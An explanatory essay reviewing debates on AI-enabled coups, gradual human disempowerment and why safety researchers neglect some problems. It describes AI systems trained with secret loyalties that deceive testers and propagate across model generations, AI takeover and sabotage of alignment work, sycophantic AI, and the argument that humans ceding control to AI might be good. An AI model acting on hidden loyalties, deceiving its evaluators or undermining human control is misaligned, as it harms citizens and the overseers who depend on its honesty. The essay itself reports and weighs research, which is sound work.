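Other replies blamed the time it takes to evaluate unfamiliar work. A researcher may see a hundred interesting links in a day, and most grand theories about AI and civilisation are bad, so it makes sense to dismiss them quickly. One commenter spent 20 to 30 minutes trying to understand the paper and did not find it easy, despite knowing its authors. He predicted that a prestigious person's recommendation would persuade more people than a 50 per cent improvement in the arguments. A critic replied that the introduction takes ten minutes to read. But even readers who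 agree may not act. One admitted that he or she had strongly supported many ideas and then done nothing about them for lack of time.

The reply closest to the critics' charge came from a reader who thought most people find these dangers vague and others "more obviously real and more shovel-ready". This resembles Kulveit's flinch, but the reader believed the reaction was more conscious and that people would endorse it if asked. Duvenaud, who takes the danger seriously, agrees that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" and thinks work on treacherous AI still needs more money. A preference for problems that are ready to work on is a preference for tractability, but it may only lower the priority of other problems, whereas a filter would exclude them.

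The same reader suggested a test that could separate the explanations. If the paper's authors wrote detailed examples, such as how a particular state might look in five years, sceptics would have to say which step they found implausible. Those who found no implausible step but still stayed away would more likely be put off by tractability, time or incentives. Kulveit's account and the replies also concern only gradual disempowerment, so they are not evidence that researchers avoided power grabs or misuse for the same reasons.

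Wei Dai's explanation could apply more widely. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem illegible if company leaders and politicians find it obscure or tend to overlook it. He thinks researchers and funders are likely to overlook the same problems, which therefore receive little work. His list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the possibility that AI systems will coordinate so well that resources and power become concentrated. An illegible problem might be easy to solve once people noticed it, so they can neglect it without judging whether it is tractable.

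Wei Dai adds that solving the legible problems can do harm, because leaders may then release an AI system while the illegible ones remain. He therefore thinks making a hidden danger obvious is almost as good as solving it. A critic in the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that leaders would stop even if they understood a danger. They also suspected that many neglected problems are rightly neglected, since the obvious dangers may well be the important ones.

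### Under the streetlight

Critics of AI safety often invoke the streetlight effect, named after a joke in which a drunk man loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. John Wentworth used the joke in his 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* to argue that most safety researchers choose easy problems over ones that humanity's survival may depend on solving.

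His main explanation doesn't require anyone to choose badly. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to make an AI system reveal what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors that humans use to check it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and switches topics. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their answers. He soon gets modest results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. His output is easy to measure, though its effect on safety is hard to determine. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob. The field could therefore behave as if it had a tractability filter even if all its members sincerely weighed the scale of their problems.

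Wentworth thinks individuals also avoid hard problems without noticing. His third character, Carol, briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to start and returns to something easier. She then justifies the switch, perhaps by saying that the easier version is useful progress or that future AI will do the rest. He also describes a company head who meets two safety thinkers and adopts the views of the one whose theory is easier to reconcile with racing ahead.

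Wentworth's argument supports the charge about power and misuse only by analogy. He is concerned with hard technical problems within alignment, and he wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability of a recent physics PhD, which would do little for the study of coups. In his story, Alice turns to technical governance as a fallback when her technical problem proves too hard. He also assumes that most researchers work where progress is easier rather than where it matters most, and acknowledges that many of them would disagree.

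The mechanism could still be stronger outside engineering, because it is even harder to tell whether a paper on democratic institutions has reduced the risk of a coup. Development economics has a similar problem. The charity evaluator GiveWell quotes a critic who complained that analysts were declining to evaluate projects they could not randomise. Researchers can hand out a medicine at random but can hardly do the same with dams, trade policy or civil service reform, so evidence accumulates about the projects that suit the method. One forum commenter, who gives no figures, says that AI safety funding has likewise leaned heavily towards technical work, probably because success there is easier to judge.

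### Making a vague problem researchable

A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of tractable problems. On this view, researchers cannot work directly on a problem such as "nobody understands what happens inside these systems" and must first turn it into a question they can answer, such as how to make a model forget a particular set of training data. Solving an easier version of a hard problem is an ordinary way to make progress, as long as somebody eventually returns to the hard one.

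The same reader thought researchers had lost as much by persisting with hopeless problems as by choosing easy ones. His example was decision theory, the study of rational choice, which he guessed had once taken about 30 per cent of alignment researchers' time. He also doubted that recruiting cleverer people would help, since the field already has plenty of physics PhDs. He would rather change what funders reward, for instance by paying more to researchers whose progress doesn't fit into conference papers. Another participant in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* thought funders would struggle to tell whom to support if good work shows no visible results for years.

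This defence applies to power grabs as well. "Stop anyone from using AI to seize a country" is too vague to be a research project, but an engineer can start testing whether a particular model secretly favours its maker. Choosing the narrower problem is reasonable if hidden loyalty really is one way a coup could succeed. It would be a mistake to then treat the rest of the problem as solved, because a president could also seize power with a robot army that obeys openly, and a test for hidden loyalty would not detect that.

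## Why do some researchers rank AI-enabled power grabs beside AI takeover?

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. The plotters they describe include a president with an obedient robot army and a company head with secretly loyal AI. The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI did not exist when they wrote in April 2025, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

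In episode 46 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance only to AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize power for themselves. Because so few people work on coup risk, he thought an extra researcher would do more good there than on AI takeover.

### Why coups need people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

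A military coup can succeed with very few soldiers. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson explains such cases with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers do not want to fight each other, so most of them join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the rest of the army goes along, even if most soldiers preferred the old government. Plotters can also call the senior commanders together and tell them that everyone in the room supports the coup. Each commander sees that the others stay silent and concludes that it is true.

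The same logic protects established democracies. A soldier who expects comrades to defend the constitution has good reason to refuse an illegal order. Plotters also need people to collect taxes and run power stations after they win. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after widespread discontent.

AI could remove both protections. A machine does not base its actions on which side others will join unless its makers train it to, and AI workers could keep the country running through a general strike. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might bring below $1. Plotters would not have to automate the whole army, and Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough for a tenth of the machines to obey them if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

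### Machines that obey one leader

Forethought names three things that would make AI-enabled coups more likely. One is singular loyalty, where the AI systems in an institution obey its leader above everyone else. This loyalty can be public. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country close to war buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first if the two conflict. The robots might later carry out an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

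A head of state could openly defend having a robot army that obeys only them, since armies are supposed to obey their commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks the drafters of the United States constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but they did not have robots in mind, and he is not confident that the text forbids a robot army that obeys the president alone. Opponents could hardly respond by installing their own AI, because the government would own the robots.

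Loyal AI could also weaken civilian checks on a leader. Civil servants sometimes refuse improper orders or leak them to the press, and an AI replacement might do neither. Cheap AI labour would let a government use powers that it lacks the staff to exercise now. It could watch far more people, or investigate every minor offence by its opponents while ignoring those of its friends.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

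The head of an AI company has no official authority over an army, so a company coup would probably depend on secret loyalties. Forethought worries most about a company that has replaced its researchers with AI systems that obey its chief executive. The chief executive could tell these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. The army might test its equipment carefully and still miss these loyalties if the AI systems that designed the equipment were already disloyal.

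There is little precedent for a company seizing a state. Davidson recalled an American fruit company that arranged a coup to protect its interests in a poor country, but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had taken over a country with its own weapons. Arms manufacturers depend on soldiers to use their weapons, and armies buy from several manufacturers, but a company with a large lead in AI might face neither obstacle.

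Secrecy would still be hard to maintain. Researchers have trained AI systems with hidden aims, but 80,000 Hours describes these examples as very basic and easy to detect. A plotter would have to hide the training records, deceive his remaining staff and make sure that no one tested a stored copy years later with better methods. Davidson told AXRP that getting away with it would be very hard with the AI of 2025. He also said that a company's main model would probably not fly drones itself, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems. Keeping all of them under the plotter's control while military contractors checked the work might be impossible.

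### The best AI in a few hands

A small group could also gain exclusive access to the strongest AI, either because a government restricts dangerous systems to a few officials or because a company keeps its best model for internal use. If AI systems came to do AI research themselves, the leading developer could quickly pull further ahead, because its systems would improve themselves faster than anyone else's.

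Exclusive access would make the other two problems worse. A president could ask a highly capable AI adviser how to get loyal machines past the legislature, and a company head could hide loyalties that auditors with weaker AI could not find. A group with exclusive access might not even need loyal machines in the army. Forethought considers cases where such a group uses superior hacking skills to take over the state's weapons, or builds its own in automated factories with no workers to raise the alarm.

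It is unclear how much a leader would gain from AI advice alone. Davidson had seen studies in which AI systems were about as persuasive as the most persuasive people, but he expected AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics. A computer can check code in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a political manoeuvre worked.

### Coups and AI takeover compared

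In both an AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup, someone builds AI that can overpower the rest of society, and the AI then does so. The difference is whether it acts for itself or for the people who control it. Many of the same weaknesses would help either attempt, such as poor security at AI companies or secrecy about what their systems can do.

An AI takeover requires AI systems to acquire aims that nobody wanted, and researchers disagree about how likely that is. Solving alignment would not prevent an AI-enabled coup, which only requires an ambitious person in the right job, because a perfectly aligned system might be aligned with a dictator's aims.

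Forethought also expects such a coup to last. Dictators today have to keep their generals and police chiefs content, but a ruler with enough AI could replace even his closest allies. He could also leave AI systems to pursue his aims indefinitely after his death. If his country led the world in AI, he might come to dominate other countries as well. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that American companies would normally compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, but a dictator could order them all to charge as much as foreign buyers would pay. Davidson considered the United States the most important case, although he thought rulers in China and Russia were in a stronger position to entrench themselves.

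Davidson also ranked coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed diseases. He argued that very few people want to kill everyone, and almost everyone else, including the powerful, wants to stop them. But many people want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI as part of their jobs. He added that he had not thought about the comparison in depth.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, about the same as his figure for AI takeover, but called the estimate "very made up". He imagined a couple of uncertain steps, such as a leader deciding to do something outrageous and the plan then working, and gave each a probability of about 40 per cent, which makes 16 per cent for two steps. He wondered whether to go higher because a president and a company offer separate routes. Such a rough estimate is very weak evidence that the two risks are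 similar in size, though it shows that Davidson thinks they are.

His ranking can hold even if a coup would be less harmful than an AI takeover, because an extra researcher achieves more on a less crowded problem. If a coup were a tenth as harmful but equally likely and tractable, the next researcher would still do more good working on it, provided it had less than a tenth as many people. Only a few dozen people work on power concentration, so this is quite possible, though it depends on who counts as working on AI takeover.

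### Routes that need no coup

Power can become concentrated through a coup, but 80,000 Hours also points to economic forces and "epistemic interference", meaning anything that makes it harder for people to understand events and act together. Some of these can concentrate power without anyone planning it.

| Route to concentrated power | Does it need a plotter? |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled power grab | Yes |
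| Governments stop depending on citizens' work and taxes | No |
| One country or company outgrows the rest of the world | Not a secret one, but it needs a deliberate effort |
| The leader in AI claims resources in space first | Not a secret one, but it needs a decision to claim them |
| AI advances too fast for most people to follow | No |
| AI advisers favour the companies that built them | Not necessarily |
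| Developers and governments keep AI secret | Not necessarily |
| AI-run lobbying and manipulation campaigns | Yes |

Employers around the world spend roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of world output. A company with a monopoly on AI that could do the same work might collect a large part of that money. It would still be difficult for a company or country to outgrow the rest of the world. It would probably have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the benefits of trade and stop its technology from leaking. 80,000 Hours is also unsure whether reaching space first would give a lasting advantage, because a latecomer might build faster spacecraft.

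Interference with people's understanding can be deliberate or accidental. If millions of people ask an AI adviser about a proposed merger between AI companies, its answers may favour its maker because the maker trained it to do so, or because nobody noticed a bias in the training. A company may keep quiet about what its systems can do because it has something to hide, or because it cannot describe them without revealing sensitive details. 80,000 Hours calls such interference the least studied of its three routes to extreme power concentration and doubts that it would be enough by itself.

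The routes could reinforce each other. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the United States puts all its AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Two companies' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate the options, while the public relies on the same companies for news and advice. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to because it already makes the decisions they want. A law against coups would not help much, since no coup has taken place. Experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours disagreed about which route matters most.

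### Power may stay distributed

Sceptics can reply that none of this will happen, because voters, courts, newspapers and rival politicians all have some power today and will try to keep it. AI may also turn out less capable than Forethought assumes, or automated research may speed up progress only briefly, so that several companies keep pace with each other and sell similar systems to everyone.

80,000 Hours accepts that this may be right, but fears that AI could advance faster than institutions can adapt. Forecasts do little to settle the matter. In one survey, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

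*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus (2023)* raises a doubt about robot armies, arguing that commercial AI succeeds partly because it works in settled institutions, and that war may not offer such conditions. Critics have pointed out since the Cold War that the complexity and uncertainty of military competition frustrate ambitious attempts to automate. AI has improved greatly since 2023, but the objection is more about the disorder of war than about what AI can do.

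This objection only partly applies to coups. Machines that would lose to a foreign army might still clear protesters from a square, and a coup may involve no fighting if everyone believes it has already succeeded. But if generals find that robots perform badly in battle and refuse to buy them, a plotter will have no robot army to turn against the state. In that case the risk from singular loyalty would lie mostly in the civil service and the police.

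History also seems to support the sceptics. More than 90 per cent of coups have happened under non-democratic governments, according to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, and regimes that mix democracy with autocracy are especially vulnerable. Forethought agrees that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, but attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect the same of their comrades. If machines replaced those soldiers, the past would be a poor guide. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the historical record cannot show how large the new risk is. History gives the sceptics less support on executive coups, which have ended democracies without AI.

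Erica De Bruin, Taeko Hiroi and Robert Kaufman, specialists in coups and democratic decline whose research Forethought cites, commented on its work before publication, though they did not necessarily agree with it. *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, in the journal *Dædalus*, makes a related point from outside AI safety. It lists AI, cyberattacks and engineered diseases among the new means of mass coercion, and doubts that democracies can still keep coercion accountable mainly through good relations between civilians and the armed forces.

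### Concentrated power might prevent other disasters

A single AI developer would have no competitors to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with each other. Fewer people would also have access to AI that could help them make a biological weapon. Someone who fears these disasters most might therefore accept or even welcome some concentration of power.

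Forethought accepts that merging AI projects could slow a dangerous race and make the technology harder to steal. But a single project would leave nobody else with comparable AI to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on one supplier, so Forethought opposes merging the projects unless other dangers make it necessary. 80,000 Hours says that governments could reduce the same dangers through regulation and international agreements, and that a contest for total power might tempt the losing side to take desperate risks. It considers the overall effect on other AI risks unclear.

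Under some assumptions, the argument for concentration has the troubling implication that preventing coups could do harm. Suppose that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future, that a human dictatorship would destroy only a tenth of it, and that a coup would remove any chance of a takeover. A coup would then be an improvement whenever the chance of a takeover was above 10 per cent. Davidson guesses that it is about 10 per cent.

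That conclusion holds only if a coup would make the world safe from AI, which seems unlikely. A coup in one country would not stop its rivals from racing. The plotter would also have to trust AI systems with enormous power while pushing aside most of the people who could oversee them. The figure of one tenth is a guess too. People willing to seize a country may well be cruel or selfish, and even a kind ruler could make his moral mistakes permanent. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine a world still governed by Victorian moral blind spots.

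The same work often reduces both dangers. For example, checking an AI system for hidden aims helps whether the system developed them itself or its maker put them there. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that efforts to prevent the two dangers conflict mainly over whether to merge AI projects or to regulate several of them.

### The plotter's own AI might betray him

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested a reason for hope. A company that can train an AI system to hide its loyalty has shown that such systems can deceive their testers, so it should worry that the system is also deceiving the company. Even a chief executive who is 95 per cent sure that it is not might be put off by a one-in-20 chance of handing the world to a hostile AI, because he already has a comfortable life.

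Davidson was not convinced, because passing tests that its makers taught it to pass doesn't show that a system can fool tests it has never seen, and the company could keep some tests back. He expected secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme unaided, because a plotter could put a large research effort into hiding the loyalty. He also thought that a company selling its AI everywhere would already have accepted some risk of misalignment, and that making the system loyal to the chief executive need not add much to that risk.

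Filan answered that a coup would require the company to spread its AI further and faster than it otherwise would, especially into the army. Davidson had not considered this. He agreed that it might discourage a company that already feared misalignment, but doubted that many companies would be so cautious.

The deterrent works only on plotters who know that their AI may be misaligned. Davidson conceded that progress on alignment could embolden plotters if everyone knew the problem had been solved. A president who wrongly trusted his robot army would also go ahead with a coup, and might rule for a while before the machines replaced him. That would begin as a coup and end as an AI takeover, so adding Davidson's two figures of 10 per cent would count some disasters twice.

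## Can people lose influence gradually even if AI systems do as they are told?

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI system turning on its makers. In a January 2025 paper that later appeared as a position paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues argued that the economy, the state and culture could gradually stop serving people even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked.

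### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as machines. A government is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, even if that is unjust. People create some of this alignment deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The rest arises because institutions need people. A factory owner who cares nothing for his workers still has to keep them alive and reasonably willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has existed in every society.

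The economy needs people as consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Culture needs people to carry it on, so an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. This has limited how destructive ideologies can become.

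The best evidence that citizens have more influence when the state needs them comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes are less involved in politics. This evidence is only suggestive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still work and pay taxes. Every rentier state also depends on human soldiers and officials, so none of them is an example of a state that doesn't need its people at all.

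### When machines can do the work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on the assumption that AI will eventually decide what needs doing and also do it, in nearly every kind of mental work, more cheaply than people.

If the argument for gradual disempowerment holds, workers can be replaced without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its competitors. Training a doctor takes years, while copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Minimum wages and payroll taxes apply to people but not machines. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which would make people easier to replace.

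Wages might rise while people do the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a curve inspired by the simulations of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. If that is right, workers would be doing well during the last years when a strike could still cause disruption.

People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people control falls from all of it to 5 per cent. They would have five times as much as before but would no longer decide how most of the economy's output is used. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence in the states around them.

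In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If people's income rose fivefold and the price of land rose twentyfold, they could afford only a quarter as much land as before, even though entertainment might cost almost nothing.

The paper's example of cultural drift is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its outbursts, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But the harm was small and companies now train the character out of their products, so this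 is also an example of people correcting the drift.

### A state that lives on AI profits

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 billion a year in taxes, with 80 billion coming from people's wages and spending and 20 billion from company profits. Over two decades, AI systems take over most jobs. The government still collects 100 billion, but now 90 billion comes from three AI companies and 10 billion from everyone else.

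Suppose a finance ministry has a billion to spend on either colleges or power stations. Colleges used to pay for themselves because graduates earned more and paid more tax. Now few graduates find work, while cheap electricity lets AI companies expand. The ministry tells its AI system to forecast revenue, and the system correctly forecasts that power stations will bring in more. This gives the ministry a financial reason to choose power stations over colleges, even though the system did as it was told.

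Citizens lose bargaining power at the same time. A month-long general strike would once have cost the government about 6.7 billion in revenue, but now it would cost about 0.8 billion. If one of the three AI companies moved abroad, the government would lose 30 billion, so even a minister who cares about voters would have to put the company's concerns first.

The government then taxes the AI companies to pay every citizen an income. This deals with poverty, but it leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because the task of keeping the economy aligned passes to a state whose own alignment is weakening. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens might become something like full-time activists, since they could only get richer by persuading the government to pay their group more. He added that the same resources could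 run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving, so supporting "legacy" humans might come to look irresponsible.

Meanwhile the three companies spend some of their profits on lobbying, and people follow the news through the companies' AI systems. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and public attitudes, with much cruder tools.

This argument is weakest on voting. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments still look after them, partly because they turn out at elections. If most citizens lived on state payments, a party that promised to cut those payments would probably lose. But the state still needs the work of pensioners' children and former colleagues, and it would need human police to clear pensioners off the streets. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI systems to propose and draft laws that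 few people can follow. That would weaken voters' influence, but nobody can yet say by how much, and the argument depends heavily on the answer.

### Davidson's doubts

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, spent a couple of days on the paper and published his rough notes as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose power in this way, but doubts that everyone would, unless the AI systems were misaligned.

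Davidson expects wealth to end up with a small number of people rather than with no one. He argues that when human wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people who can have AI systems invest for them. Even if some AI systems earned wages, competition would keep those wages low, because anyone can make more copies of a worker that runs on chips. If AI wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent.

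People with money would also remain the main customers for culture, choosing what to pay for even if AI systems produced nearly everything they watched and read. Those who fell for manipulative content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

As for the state, Davidson cannot see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose control. He argues that only a few dozen people would have to coordinate, and that they would have truthful and highly intelligent advisers to warn them. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each side can punish cheating later. He asks for concrete cases in which competition would push states to do something deadly to people, such as giving up food production, and for an estimate of how strong the push would be.

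A moderate degree of misalignment might not last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, they would become more aligned and progress would speed up. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

Davidson concludes that gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at misalignment and power concentration but not an important risk of its own. He guesses, without giving a calculation, that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment technically solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If each of those two had a 10 per cent chance, roughly his guesses for an American coup and for AI takeover, the chance of all humans being disempowered this way would be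 about 1 per cent.

One of the paper's authors objected to Davidson's standard in the comments, arguing that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the two leading ones. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

### Whose instructions?

Kulveit's own reply depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, he agrees that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment. But developers usually aim for something more modest, a system that does what they want and approve of and handles conflicts between their wishes tolerably well, and he thinks the danger remains with AI of that kind. Davidson understood the distinction and still disagreed, saying that if AI were aligned in this modest sense, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

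Part of their dispute is about whom the AI systems would serve.

| Whom the AI systems serve | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Government departments and companies, as institutions | The institutions grow and protect themselves, and even the people formally in charge lose influence |
| A president or a few owners | Power concentration |
| Each person separately | It depends on whether the systems can strike deals that protect people |
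| Humanity as a whole | Little danger of this kind |

Kulveit expects the AI systems inside institutions to serve the institutions. He does not think a few dozen people control a state or a large company, because the person at the top often serves the organisation more than it serves them. If the American government's AI systems served the government in general, officials would end up approving decisions they had not really made. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist that.

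Davidson asked why the people in office would not see this coming and change the AI systems' goals, and why a system that served the state would not pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people. Duvenaud gives an example that partly answers him. A government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want its instructions to favour world peace and others want them to favour the country's own interests, so the instructions combine both. Factions keep fighting over the wording. The system ends up helping one power structure to grow, and everyone else permanently loses influence. No one loses control of the system in this example, but some people hold power at the end, which is closer to Davidson's view than to the claim that everyone loses.

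### Owning things without controlling them

Kulveit replied to the point about capital that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Taxing AI to support people depends on the state in the same way. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter speaking for Kulveit pointed out that losing property becomes more dangerous when wages disappear. Someone who loses their savings today can still go to work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

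That reply seems right, and Davidson's own remedy only partly deals with it. He suggests that governments give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then not need a new political decision every year, but they would still depend on future governments to leave the investments alone.

Ownership is also uneven. At the time of the debate, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The commenter speaking for Kulveit thought AI systems inside such companies could build on their advantage. Davidson and another reader replied that the rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so the gains would go to the people allowed to invest. Davidson has the better argument, and gains limited to those people would again concentrate power.

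Kulveit argues more broadly that formal power may stop being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, as its distant predecessors did in the 13th century, but in those days the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money.

A reader of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings did not lose power gently. The English executed Charles I and deposed James II, and after the French executed Louis XVI, British kings gave up the rest of their power without a fight. If AI followed that pattern, machines would seize some countries by force and others would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover.

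In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as an example of people losing influence gradually. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. No one had to overthrow them. Many of them stayed comfortable, so the example supports the idea of relative disempowerment but provides little evidence about whether people would go hungry.

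Kulveit also objected that Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He claimed that people in India and Pakistan with almost no money run anonymous Twitter accounts that influence right-wing American debate, and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Ownership is not very reassuring, since people already own the companies that produce clickbait.

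Another reader gave a better reason for hope. Witty writers were scarce in the 18th century, so the French court read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges. AI would make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 per cent of all content, theirs might be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose it because they preferred its message. This works only if people can find that content and still prefer it after years of reading the other 99 per cent.

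### Would the people at the top stop it?

Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view by imagining about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their products. In this scenario, buyers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling versions that give unwelcome warnings. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that the distant future doesn't matter or that AI deserves to inherit the world. To stay competitive, they use AI systems that put more than 99 per cent of the value they create towards the systems' own aims. Countries cannot agree to stop, because each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its secret training data, and they don't trust each other's AI.

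He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he assumed that people in this future would live very long lives. He also expected fewer people to hold power, which would make agreement easier. The version in which AI takes 99 per cent for itself already involves misalignment. If alignment was solved, he had to suppose that companies would sell flattering AI and then deceive themselves about it so thoroughly that even their own staff had no honest system to consult.

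The co-author who had objected to Davidson's standard of plausibility proposed simpler reasons why leaders might fail. A leader might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, who might lose their positions well before the hundred years ended if they refused. Rivals who all want to cooperate may also disagree about how to divide the gains, because there is often no obviously correct split. The same author worried most that safer AI may perform much worse, in which case competition could stop companies from using an alignment method even if researchers knew one that worked.

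Duvenaud reduces the disagreement to whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent. He imagines small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race, or each might try to make binding threats before the others do. A state with a weaker diplomat might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing out later. He says he is not certain that loyal personal AI would fail to solve such problems.

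He also compares people to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans loyally represent the monkeys, but they cannot always earn as much as humans who work for themselves, so their side shrinks. Companies and governments bid for the land or tax it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and rent then bankrupts them. The analogy assumes that representing someone is a handicap, but Davidson sees no reason why an AI system that invests for a person should do worse than one that invests for itself.

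The early steps of the argument hold up well in this exchange. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, and Davidson accepts that states would have less reason to care about citizens whose work had no value. He also accepts that markets and cultural change could take power from most people without anyone trying to seize it. The claim that the economy, the state and culture will make each other worse is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues show that their influence on each other can do harm, but Davidson asks why three systems that start out in decent condition would not keep each other that way, and nobody in the discussion measured which effect is stronger.

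The last step of the argument, from most people losing influence to everyone losing it, is the weakest. It requires misaligned AI, or leaders who see the danger and still fail to agree, or institutions that the people running them no longer control. All three are possible, but the support for them consists of analogies and invented stories. Whether a few people remain in charge matters for policy, because others can hold them to account or try to make them share power. Most people may not care much about the difference, because they would lose their influence either way.

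### Would losing control be bad?

Davidson also questions the paper's assumption that handing decisions to AI is a loss. He argues that people can be selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control to better-motivated machines could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in control in that situation to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum copy of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of power might even be good from an impartial point of view, just as few people regret that the aristocracy lost its influence through industrialisation.

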